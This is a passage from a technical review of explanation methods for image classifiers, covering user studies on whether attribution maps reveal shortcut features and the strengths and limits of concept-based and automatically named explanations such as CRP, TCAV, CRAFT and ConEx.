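| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, people rated the shortcut classifier two points lower than the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was the same for both. For every method, most people said that the shortcut classifier's maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, but some of them still recommended the classifier for sale.

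Participants rejected the other faulty classifiers more firmly. One had been trained on wrong labels, one had random weights in its top layer, and one was shown dog breeds that were not in its training data. In these cases, people relied mainly on the predicted labels, which were often visibly wrong, and paid little attention to the maps. A classifier that relies on a shortcut is more dangerous in this respect, because it can give the right label for the wrong reason. Adebayo and colleagues add that many people are familiar with dog breeds and might rely less on the labels in a field they do not know.

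The study from 2022 compared confirmation and discovery directly. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, gave the same kind of rating to a sound dog classifier and to one with a shortcut. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcut features and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, scores for named concepts based on concept vectors, the training images with the most influence on the prediction, or only the predictions. These were the median ratings:

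| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led unwarned participants to reject the classifier with the shortcut, and that warned participants rejected it only when they had concept scores. This is a fair summary if rejection means a rating below the middle of the scale. But unwarned participants who had SmoothGrad maps rated it 3, while those who had only predictions rated it 4, so the maps seem to have raised some doubt. We can't tell from a rating whether a person had identified the shortcut or just found the maps unconvincing.

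The median for SmoothGrad was 3 on a five-point scale with or without the warning, even though knowing what to look for should make the maps more useful. Medians on such a scale are coarse and may not show a small improvement. But the result is consistent with the caption experiment, in which people also knew what to look for and did no better than chance.

### The right image

An attribution map can only highlight a tag that is in the image, so to find such a shortcut, somebody must look at an image that contains it and at a map for the class it supports. How hard this is depends on how common the feature is. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC had a copyright tag, so anyone who looked at maps for ten random horse photographs had a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. If only one photograph in a hundred had a tag, the chance would be 10%, and it would take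 about 220 maps to raise it to 89%. The person would still have to realise that the tag was important.

A network that relies on a tag might also produce unusual maps for images without one. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that tag-reliant networks and normal networks produced for the same untagged images. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the four methods. By their rule of thumb, this is only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. However, someone judging a single network has no normal version to compare it with, so they would not know that its maps are unusual.

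Other shortcuts are present in the image but hard to see. In one condition, the researchers blurred the background of all images of one class. They knew about the blur and used images that contained it, but the maps still had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.35 to an ideal map of the blurred area. To identify the shortcut from such a map, a person would have to notice that a faintly marked region was slightly out of focus and then think of sharpness as a possible cue.

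*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure how well an explanation method can reveal shortcut features that nobody knows in advance, and concludes, more optimistically, that some methods may be effective. Its measure can compare different types of explanation, whereas SSIM works only for pictures. But it evaluates the methods, not observers, and the information in an explanation is useful only if an observer notices it. In the studies by Adebayo and colleagues, people often did not act on differences that the maps showed.

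These findings are consistent with the real discoveries people have made with maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tags without suspecting them beforehand, but at first missed the padding on the aeroplane photographs. Published discoveries cannot show how many shortcuts people have missed, but experiments with planted features can at least give an estimate.

### Predicting what the network will do

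In Colin and colleagues' experiments, people predicted a classifier's answers without having to name anything. In each of the three sessions, they studied five images and then made predictions for seven new ones without maps. In the husky and wolf task, the classifier was wrong on half of the photographs, so people who judged by the animal alone would have scored 50%.

In the last session, people scored 84.1% with Grad-CAM maps and 62.9% without. If everyone who had understood the role of the background was always right and everyone else guessed, then 68% of people with the maps had understood it, compared with 26% of those without. This calculation is rough, and the true shares are uncertain because people can also learn part of a rule. But the improvement is large, and the comparison is between two separate groups, unlike in the earlier wolf experiment.

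Another group of participants studied fake explanations, which marked whatever stands out in a photograph, regardless of the classifier. They scored 61.4%, slightly less than people with no maps. The advantage of real maps is therefore unlikely to come from coloured overlays making people look more carefully.

In a second task, the classifier separated leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. Here too the maps helped, but the ranking of the methods changed. The table shows accuracy over all three sessions relative to people without maps, whose score counts as 1:

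| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 |

For the leaves, the improvement was statistically significant for every method in the table except Grad-CAM. For the wolves, it was significant only for Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a method that covers parts of the image. This may be because a coarse patch of colour is enough to indicate snow, whereas leaf veins and edges require finer detail. If so, an observer would need some idea of the answer before choosing the best method.

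No method helped with the ImageNet photographs, which showed two similar animals, kit foxes and red foxes. Colin and colleagues compared the highlighted regions of the two classes, using a measure that imitates human judgements of similarity. The more alike these regions were, the less useful the maps were to people. The ears of two foxes, for example, are harder to tell apart than snow and grass. The comparison covers only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Maps that scored higher for faithfulness were, if anything, less useful.

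### The evidence from 68 studies

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 included a comparison without maps. Of these, 26 reported a benefit in at least one condition, 33 reported no effect in at least one, and 14 reported that maps made people perform worse. Many studies appear in more than one group, and the counts don't reflect effect sizes. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

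The results depended strongly on the task. The evidence that maps helped was most consistent when people had to detect a bias in a classifier. Maps also helped people learn how a classifier distinguished similar categories, as with the leaves, and how to make such distinctions themselves. They consistently failed to explain why a classifier confused two similar classes, as with the foxes. Little convincing evidence showed that maps improved people's answers when they classified images themselves with help from a network. Müller's explanation is that maps help when people need to know which part of an image the network is using, and help much less when people need other information.

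When people judged a network, maps usually helped more if its prediction was wrong. The border experiment fits this pattern, since people were better at detecting the border's influence than at ruling it out. Similarly, in a study of doctors who examined medical images with a network's help, maps improved diagnoses when the disease was present but led the doctors to see disease in healthy patients.

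A benefit in this review means that people did better with maps than without, whether or not their readings were reliable. Müller counts both studies of faulty dog classifiers as evidence that maps help to detect bias, because the maps moved people's ratings in the right direction. Adebayo and colleagues concluded from the same ratings that the maps were of limited use, because people did not clearly reject the flawed classifiers. Both descriptions are accurate, but anyone deciding whether to approve a classifier needs the stricter standard of whether people clearly reject flawed ones.

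The review covers studies published up to February 2024, and more recent results also give little reason to trust an unaided reading. In the 2025 colour-scale experiment by Labarta and colleagues, people with maps did hardly better than chance. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) includes features that people could locate but not name, a failure that most of the earlier experiments could not detect. For example, someone can correctly say that a border mattered without knowing whether the network responded to its darkness, its straight edges or the smaller picture inside it.

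## Do maps split by concept remove the guesswork?

An ordinary attribution map adds up everything a network detected at each position. Several methods are designed to separate this total, so that a viewer can see what the network detected as well as where. Achtibat and colleagues developed one of them, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which makes a separate map for each channel that contributed to a prediction. CRP produced the concept-level maps that did best in the border experiment.

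### One map per channel

CRP extends relevance propagation, which follows a simple rule at every layer. Suppose unit j in one layer adds up contributions from the units in the layer before it. Unit i contributes its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection, z_ij = a_i × w_ij, and all the contributions add up to z_j. Relevance propagation divides unit j's share of the class score, called its relevance R_j, in the same proportions:

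R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

A unit that supplied 30% of the total receives 30% of the relevance. Each unit adds up what it receives, and software repeats this step layer by layer down to the pixels. This rule preserves the total relevance, so the pixel scores add up to the class score.

CRP adds a condition that lets relevance through only at chosen channels:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) × δ_j × R_j

Here δ_j is 1 if unit j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 if it doesn't. Any relevance that reaches the pixels must have passed through a chosen channel, and the sum of the pixel scores is that channel's contribution to the prediction. A user can choose the channels, but Achtibat and colleagues usually let software pick those with the most relevance.

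The ordinary map gave the spot a score of 1.0 for both tomato classifiers. Suppose redness and roundness each have their own channel. In classifier A, redness supplied 0.8 of the total, so CRP makes one map for the redness channel, with 0.8 at the spot, and another for the roundness channel, with 0.2 there. The two values are swapped for classifier B, so the difference between the classifiers is now visible.

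However, both maps highlight the same spot, and software labels them with channel numbers rather than the words "redness" and "roundness", so somebody still has to find out what each channel detects.

### Names from reference images

Reference images are supposed to supply this information. Singla and Feizi followed the usual method and chose the images that most activated a channel. Achtibat and colleagues instead chose the images in which the channel was most relevant to a prediction, and showed only the parts that the channel's map highlighted.

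The two choices can differ because a channel may respond strongly to something that the later layers do not use or that they count against the class. In one network, four channels responded to buttons. In a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, while one for laptop keys had negative relevance. In a photograph of a laptop, this was almost reversed. An observer who knew only the activations might have called all four channels "button" and missed how the network distinguished the two devices.

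For the photograph of the Northern Flicker, the ordinary map drew attention to the head. CRP also found relevant channels on the body and wings, and the dotted texture of the plumage contributed most. This improves on the ordinary map, which would have led many viewers to miss the dots.

Achtibat and colleagues named the channels "red spot", "black eyes", "dots" and "elongated dots and stripes", and say that such names rest on their "subjective understanding" of the reference images. Other observers might choose different names. The "red spot" channel also contributed at a red stripe in the tail feathers, so "red" might be a better name. Eight or twelve red patches greatly narrow the possibilities, but they cannot show whether the channel would respond to a red square or an orange spot.

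### Channels that don't match one concept

Some channels have no single good name. Achtibat and colleagues examined channel 361 of a network trained on ImageNet, which helped the network recognise safes by the lettering of a watermark. The same channel responded to watermarks on whistles, mops and can openers, but also to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. "Watermark" would be wrong for the puma. "Thin pale lines" would cover every case, but would hide that the channel detects a shortcut feature in some classes and part of the real object in others. Software can help by choosing separate reference images for "safe" and "puma", since relevance depends on the class.

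The opposite can also happen, with one concept spread over several channels. Suppose the tomato classifiers have no separate channels for redness and roundness. Instead, channel 1 measures the average of the two, and channel 2 measures half of redness minus roundness. The classifiers can still compute the same scores as before:

- Classifier A: score = 1.0 × channel 1 + 0.6 × channel 2
- Classifier B: score = 1.0 × channel 1 − 0.6 × channel 2

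For a ripe tomato, channel 1 is 1 and channel 2 is 0. CRP therefore gives both classifiers a map with 1.0 at the spot for channel 1 and an empty map for channel 2. The maps are identical again, although the classifiers rely on different properties. Splitting a map by channel separates the concepts only if the network encodes them in separate channels, but Achtibat and colleagues expect that groups of channels often encode a concept together.

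### Concept vectors

A concept vector avoids this problem because it can combine any number of channels. It is a direction in a layer's activations that separates examples of a concept from other examples. Kim and colleagues use such vectors in a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV):

1. The user collects images that show the concept, such as 30 photographs of striped things, and a set of random images.
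2. Software passes them all through the network and records the activations in one layer.
3. It trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the concept's side.
4. For each image x of a class, it calculates how the class score would change if the activations moved slightly in this direction.

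If f(x) stands for the activations and h for the rest of the network, which turns them into the class score, this sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. If moving towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 180 of 200 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. The exact way of fitting the vector may matter less, since *FastCAV* (2025) uses a faster calculation and reports similar TCAV explanations.

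In the example with mixed channels, one more unit of redness raises both channels by 0.5. This raises A's score by 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and B's by 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, so the sensitivities show a difference that the channel maps did not. But the TCAV score depends only on whether each sensitivity is positive, so both classifiers would score 1 for redness and also for roundness.

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, make the same objection to the score, and add that TCAV doesn't show where in an image the network recognised the concept. To map the concept, their method adds up a layer's channels as Grad-CAM does, but takes the weights from the concept vector instead of the class gradients. To measure the concept's contribution, it applies Integrated Gradients to the channels and counts only the attributions from channels linked to the concept, at positions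 where the concept's map is active.

De Santis and colleagues tested this by training five networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They printed a letter for the class on some of the training images, with the share ranging from none to all across the networks. The more images had letters, the more often a wrong letter misled the network. The contributions that Visual-TCAV calculated followed this trend, while TCAV gave the animals and objects similar scores in all networks except the one whose training images all had letters.

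That last network unexpectedly ignored the letter Z on the zebras and called an image "zebra" whenever the letters for cucumber and taxi were missing. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z almost no credit. A user who had tested only the Z would have learned that it didn't matter, but not what the network used instead.

Both methods require the user to think of the concept first, so they help with confirmation but not with discovery, in the terms of the planted-feature experiments. For example, nobody would have collected pictures of copyright tags to test a horse classifier without already suspecting that it relied on them.

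The name a user gives a concept may also be inaccurate. Kim and colleagues fitted a vector to pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to sort images of stripes. The three images closest to the vector showed pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. The vector represents whatever separates the chosen images from the others, which may be more or less than the user meant.

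### Letting software propose the concepts

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) tried to remove the need for a list of concepts. Their method, ACE, cuts 50 images of a class into segments at three scales, which should capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, passes it through the network, and groups the segments that produce similar activations in a late layer. It then discards segments that fit their group badly and calculates a TCAV score for each group.

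For police vans, ACE found that the tyres and the police logo were important. For basketball, the players' jerseys were more important than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they looked at for this class. Nobody had to suspect the jerseys in advance, but a person still had to recognise them in the segments. The paper describes its names for these groups of segments as a "subjective interpretation".

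ACE has to fill the area around each segment with a plain colour, which may itself affect the network, and can put each segment into only one group. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, use rectangular crops instead and allow each crop to contain several concepts. They write the activations as a table A with one row per crop and one column per channel, and look for two smaller tables without negative numbers such that

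A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W describes one concept as a pattern of activations, and U gives the amount of each concept in each crop. For example, if the pattern for concept 1 is (2, 1, 0) in three channels and the pattern for concept 2 is (0, 1, 3), a crop with activations of (2, 2, 3) contains one unit of each. Because there are no negative numbers, concepts can't cancel each other out.

If a concept makes no sense to the user, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeat the procedure in an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged several things into one concept. It measures each concept's importance by varying the amounts of all concepts and calculating how much of the variation in the output depends on that concept. It can also make an attribution map for each concept.

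Fel and colleagues apply CRAFT to a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network had labelled "shovel". CRAFT finds two main concepts, which the researchers name "dirt" and "ski pants" based on crops from other images of the shovel class. People often wear ski pants when they clear snow, so the network had apparently mistaken the space suit for winter clothing.

HU-MCD is a newer method of this kind. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, based it on an earlier method, MCD, which represents each concept by several directions instead of one. The three methods divide the work as follows:

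| Method | How it cuts up images | How it groups the pieces | How it scores a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Segments at three scales | By distance between activations | TCAV score |
| CRAFT | Rectangular crops | By factorising the activations | Effect of varying the concept on the output |
| HU-MCD | Outlines from the Segment Anything Model | By shared sets of directions | The concept's share of the class score |

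HU-MCD also makes the network's layers ignore the area around a segment instead of filling that area with colour. Its scores add up exactly to the class score only if they include a remainder that belongs to none of the concepts.

The Segment Anything Model was trained on object outlines that people had drawn or checked. Grobrügge and colleagues think this is why its segments are easy to understand. But the segments therefore reflect how people divide up a scene, and the network being explained may use something that has no outline, such as blur or the colour of the light.

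### Do people recognise these concepts?

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE with 30 people. When participants saw six segments, they identified the one from a different concept 99% of the time. When they saw four segments from one concept and four random segments from the same class, they chose the concept segments as the more meaningful group 95.6% of the time.

The participants also described each concept in one word, and on average 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one group of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". So people can agree almost perfectly that some images belong together and still disagree about what they have in common.

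Grobrügge and colleagues set a harder task. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) had introduced it for a method called ICE. Forty-one people saw an image with one part highlighted and had to match that part to one of five concepts from the same class. They also said which of the concepts they could recognise.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts that people found recognisable |
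|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% |

The researchers excluded anyone who matched fewer than 20% of the concepts correctly, the rate expected from guessing, which makes all three results look slightly better. The comparison between the methods is fair because each participant saw all three. However, it covers only ten classes, and people did not recognise about a third of the concepts even with the best method.

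ACE did so much worse here than in its own study partly because the alternatives were other concepts from the same class rather than random segments. This is closer to what an observer needs to do, since someone who wants to know why a network recognised a bird has to tell "wing" from "tail". MCD had a similar problem, in that people's written descriptions of the same concept were hardly more alike than their descriptions of different ones.

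Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on the three prediction tasks of Colin and colleagues and report a significant improvement on two of them. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains, people do well on this test by finding rules that also hold for new images, so a good score doesn't show that they would have named the concepts correctly.

### The influence of the example images

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined methods that, like TCAV, start with labelled examples of concepts. They used two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same scene-recognition network. A simple method that looks for correlations between concepts and predictions linked "ice hockey arena" to grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards when it used ADE20k, but to playthings and roads when it used Pascal. For "corn field",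 the method produced the concept "dog" only with Pascal.

The concept vectors also differed between the collections. The researchers fitted vectors for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box", to each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well within their own collection, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Two such different vectors could still lead to similar TCAV scores, so the final explanations would not necessarily conflict. But it is hard to maintain that either "box" vector captures how the network itself represents a box. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using example images that resemble the network's training data.

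They also argue that a concept should be easier to learn than the class it explains. If a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets, it presumably has to recognise toilets first. To test this, they trained linear classifiers on the activations of a standard network. The median average precision was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the classes. The five most important concepts for "bathroom", including "toilet" and "shower", were all harder to learn than the class itself.

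This is a good reason to suspect that some of the concepts only accompany what the network uses. But the test can't settle whether the network uses a concept, because a network doesn't need to find every toilet to use the ones it does find, and small objects in cluttered rooms are difficult for any classifier.

Their best-known recommendation is to use no more than 32 concepts in an explanation. In a study with 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, participants marked which concepts they saw in an image and then guessed which of four classes the network had chosen:

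| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct guesses from marked concepts | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images only | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

In the first three rows, the guess is the class with the highest score, given the concepts that the participant had marked. More concepts made the task slower and the marking less complete, but hardly changed the accuracy of the guesses. The limit of 32 comes mainly from a separate question about preference, in which 82% of participants said they would prefer 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% wanted 64. Nobody in this part of the study had to work with more than 32. The comparison with example images is more worrying for concept-based methods, because ten images without any concepts were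 almost as useful and took less time.

### Does the explanation lead to the prediction?

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) describes automatically discovered concepts as "faithful but unnamed" and proposes a way for software to name them. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) disputes that such concepts are faithful.

They start from the idea that a faithful explanation should allow someone to work out the network's answer. An explanation consists of the amount of each concept in the image and the importance of each concept for each class. Kumar and Ahuja combine these in the simplest possible way:

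score of class i = Σ_k importance of concept k for class i × amount of concept k

They turn the scores into probabilities and compare them with those of the network:

error = ½ Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|

If the network gives 70% to "dog" and 30% to "wolf", and the explanation gives 50% to each, the error is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The highest possible error is 1.

In a test of the measure, replacing the importance values of a perfect explanation with random numbers raised the error sharply, as it should. Two measures from earlier papers did not change, because they do not use the importance values.

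They then tested seven methods on a network that recognises 101 kinds of objects, with five concepts per class. The results for five of them, and for a completely random explanation, were as follows:

| Explanation | Error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.883 | 1.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

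CRAFT's explanations usually point to the right class, although its error alone makes it seem no better than chance. If the network is almost certain of its answer, an error of 0.878 means that the explanation assigns that answer a probability of only about 12%, which is still more than it assigns any other class.

CRAFT, ICE, MCD and HU-MCD find separate concepts for each class, using only images of that class. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that the concepts of one class work badly on images of another, which spoils the probabilities of all the other classes. This may not matter to someone who only asks what in the photograph looked like a shovel, but someone who asks why the network chose "shovel" and not "broom" needs both scores to be right. The test also covers only the final layer and does not include ACE, TCAV or CRP.

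Many earlier claims of faithfulness relied on deleting concepts from an image and measuring how much worse the network did. Kumar and Ahuja object that it is unclear how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and that the altered images may be so unnatural that the network behaves unpredictably. Grobrügge and colleagues had used such a test to show that HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD. With the new measure, HU-MCD was more faithful only when both methods used few concepts.

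Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, test their explanations by adding image content instead of deleting it. They extract six concepts for a class, find a typical crop for each, join the six crops into one picture, and give it to the network. With concepts from the last convolutional layer of a residual network, the network gave the picture the intended label for 94.1% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. When they took the crops only from images that the network had assigned to other classes, it still did so for 71.0%. For example, the network labelled a picture "basketball" when its crops came from images labelled "balloon", "racket", "volleyball", "wooden spoon" and "rugby ball".

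This is good evidence that the crops contain something the network uses, though for an earlier layer the two figures were only 56.3% and 30.0%. The test also exposed a poor explanation that looked convincing. The crops for "Alaskan malamute" clearly showed a dog of the right type, but the network's top label for them was "Eskimo dog".

### Concepts built into the network

If a network has to compute its output from concepts, an explanation cannot misrepresent how those concepts lead to the output. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds such a network. At a chosen layer, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at each position as a combination of at most 8, 16 or 32 concepts, drawn from a set of 8,192 or 16,384. The later layers receive only this combination, so they can't use anything it leaves out.

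The other layers are of a special type whose output, for any given image, is exactly a weighted sum of its input. Two equations therefore hold without approximation:

class score = Σ contributions of the concepts

concept activation = Σ contributions of the pixels

FaCT's concepts are not tied to single channels or single classes, which addresses two of the problems described above, mixed channels and separate concepts for each class. The method lowers accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points. It is also consistent with Kumar and Ahuja's results, in which a sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, though they did not test FaCT. But FaCT explains only networks of its own design, so it can't help someone understand an ordinary network already in use.

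In a study, 38 volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as much easier to interpret than the channels of a comparable network. Adding a map to each reference image raised the ratings further, particularly for simple patterns from early layers, such as upward curves. The ratings don't measure whether the meanings participants thought they saw were correct.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use FaCT to examine a photograph of basketball that their network labelled "volleyball". Four concepts contributed to the scores for both sports, and the researchers call them "ball", "jersey", "person with shirt" and "limbs". When they used software to name the same concepts, its names matched theirs for the first two, but it called the third "rugby" and the fourth "flexible". The contributions to the score are exact whichever names are used, so they are no reason to prefer one name over the other.

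## Can software name the concept instead of a person?

The names "rugby" and "flexible" came from software. Many researchers now use software to name concepts because nobody has time to study reference images for thousands of channels. They use two kinds of model. A language model can list the features that a heron or an ox usually has. A vision-language model, such as CLIP, has learned from captioned pictures to turn pictures and text into vectors that are similar when the text fits the picture.

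### From a list of words to a map

ACE and CRAFT start with pieces of images, which a person then has to name. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, start with the names. Their method, also called ConEx, has five steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class. For the red-winged blackbird, its list includes "red shoulder patches", "yellow wing bar" and "black pointed beak".
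2. GroundedSAM, a segmentation model that takes text as input, searches photographs of the class for each attribute and outlines what it finds.
3. Two filters remove unsuitable attributes.
4. Software computes a concept vector for each remaining attribute from 100 outlined segments that show it and 100 that show other attributes.
5. For a new photograph, software uses the vector to map where the concept appears, and combines this map with one from relevance propagation.

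The first filter keeps an attribute only if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15% of the photographs of its class. The second requires the outlined regions to overlap with the object by at least 20%, measured as the area shared by the regions and the object divided by the total area they cover together. If the outlined regions cover 300 pixels, the bird covers 900, and they share 240, the overlap is 240 / (300 + 900 − 240) = 25%. For ImageNet, 3,602 concepts passed, or fewer than four per class on average.

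The combined map multiplies two values at each position:

importance = presence of the concept × relevance of the concept's channels

If "long sharp beak" has a presence of 0.9 on a heron's beak and 0.1 on its legs, and the relevance is 0.5 in both places, the map shows 0.45 on the beak and 0.05 on the legs. ConEx also blanks out each concept's region and measures how much the probability of the class falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gives the concept a weight of (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.9 ≈ 0.33. The final map is the sum of all the concept maps, each multiplied by its concept's weight.

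Blanking out a beak removes its colour, shape and texture together, so the weight applies to the region rather than to the property in the label. The concept vectors can have the same problem. GPT-4o's list for the golden retriever includes both "golden or cream coat" and "wavy fur", and GroundedSAM would probably outline much the same part of the dog for each. The two concepts would then have nearly the same example segments and vector, so ConEx could not show whether the network responded to the colour or the waviness.

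### What people made of the concepts

Elisha and colleagues gave 58 people nearly the same matching task as the HU-MCD study, again with five candidate concepts for each highlighted part. Participants also described the concepts they recognised in one or two words. Software then scored how similar the descriptions were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1.

| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
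|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |

Each participant again saw all three methods, and ConEx did best on every measure. But the study covers only five classes, and participants could choose up to three of the five candidates or none. If an answer counted as correct whenever it included the right candidate, someone who always picked three at random would score 60%. Participants also failed to recognise about three in ten ConEx concepts, although each concept began as a plain English phrase.

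The study compared people's descriptions with each other, not with GPT-4o's phrases, so it doesn't show whether people would have called the "wavy fur" segments that. In a separate test, participants rated how well the concept lists for ten classes matched their class, and the average was 8.5 out of 10. The high score is unsurprising, since GPT-4o had to list features of each class. It would presumably be just as high if the network recognised golden retrievers by the lawn they stood on rather than by the listed features.

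### Concepts that are not on the list

ConEx cannot find a concept that GPT-4o did not propose. Asked about horses, a language model is unlikely to mention copyright tags. Even if it did, and the tag passed the first filter because it appears on a fifth of the horse photographs, the tag would lie outside the horse and reduce the overlap. Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts which make sense to people may reduce the influence of background artefacts on explanations. This is a disadvantage for anyone looking for shortcuts, because an explanation should show when the network relies on the background. They also warn that social biases in the language model could carry over into the explanations.

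A fixed vocabulary also limits methods that label the network's channels. Network dissection, an early method, compares the places where a channel is active with outlines people have drawn around known concepts in images. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, point out that a comprehensive set of these outlined images is hard to obtain. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced the outlines with CLIP, which they used to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a large collection. Their software records how strongly a channel responds to the same images and picks the word whose scores best match the responses. It labelled five layers of a network in four minutes, and the labels were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen channels.

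Oikarinen and Weng also measured the effect of the word list. Each output of a classifier has a known meaning, the name of its class, so they could compare the chosen label with the right one:

| Word list | Similarity of the chosen label to the class name |
|---|---|
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 class names | 0.97 |

The network and the images were the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the list. For hidden channels, nobody knows in advance which words the list should include.

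*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes software that labels a network's channels from a list that the user provides. SemanticLens averages the CLIP vectors of the image crops that activate a channel most and looks for the closest label. If no label fits better than an empty text, the channel gets none. Several channels that helped a network recognise oxen remained unlabelled, so the researchers had to identify the concepts themselves by looking at the channels' images. They found palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, which were shortcuts missing from their list that often accompany oxen in the training photographs.

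Even with a suitable list, researchers may miss channels that matter. In a network for detecting skin cancer, Dreyer and colleagues used labels such as "ruler", "band-aid" and "red skin" to find 40 of 512 channels that responded to irrelevant things. They removed these channels, but adding a red tint to images without melanoma still lowered the network's accuracy on them by more than 20%. The network had apparently also encoded redness in channels that they did not find with the labels.

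*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model add words to the list. LINE starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the channel strongly and five random ones. The language model proposes a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and software measures how strongly these activate the channel. After ten rounds, the concept with the highest activation becomes the label. For one channel, the starting words included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final label was "weightlifting". On average, a newly proposed concept became the label for 25% of channels.

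However, the starting words matter. LINE failed to find "graduation attire" for one channel, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to starting words that were unrelated to the concept. LINE also needs an image generator that can draw the concept, which may not exist for medical or satellite images. People therefore still make choices that affect the names, such as which starting words and images to use and how good a match must be.

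### Images with and without the concept

The images that activate a channel most can suggest the wrong name even when the right one is on the list. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that responds to spider webs. Nearly all the images that activate it most also show a spider, and several labelling methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", although pictures of spiders do not activate it strongly. The paper's method also uses similar images that activate the feature less than average. These showed insects and spiders but no webs, so the method discounted the animals and chose "spider web". The method can also discount too much. For a feature that responded to elephants, the comparison images showed other animals from the same habitat, and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant.

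To check a label properly, one has to ask two questions. Recall is the share of images with the concept that activate the channel, and precision is the share of activating images that contain the concept. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a channel that detects pets. Among six images, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it responds only to the dogs and the cat:

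| Label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
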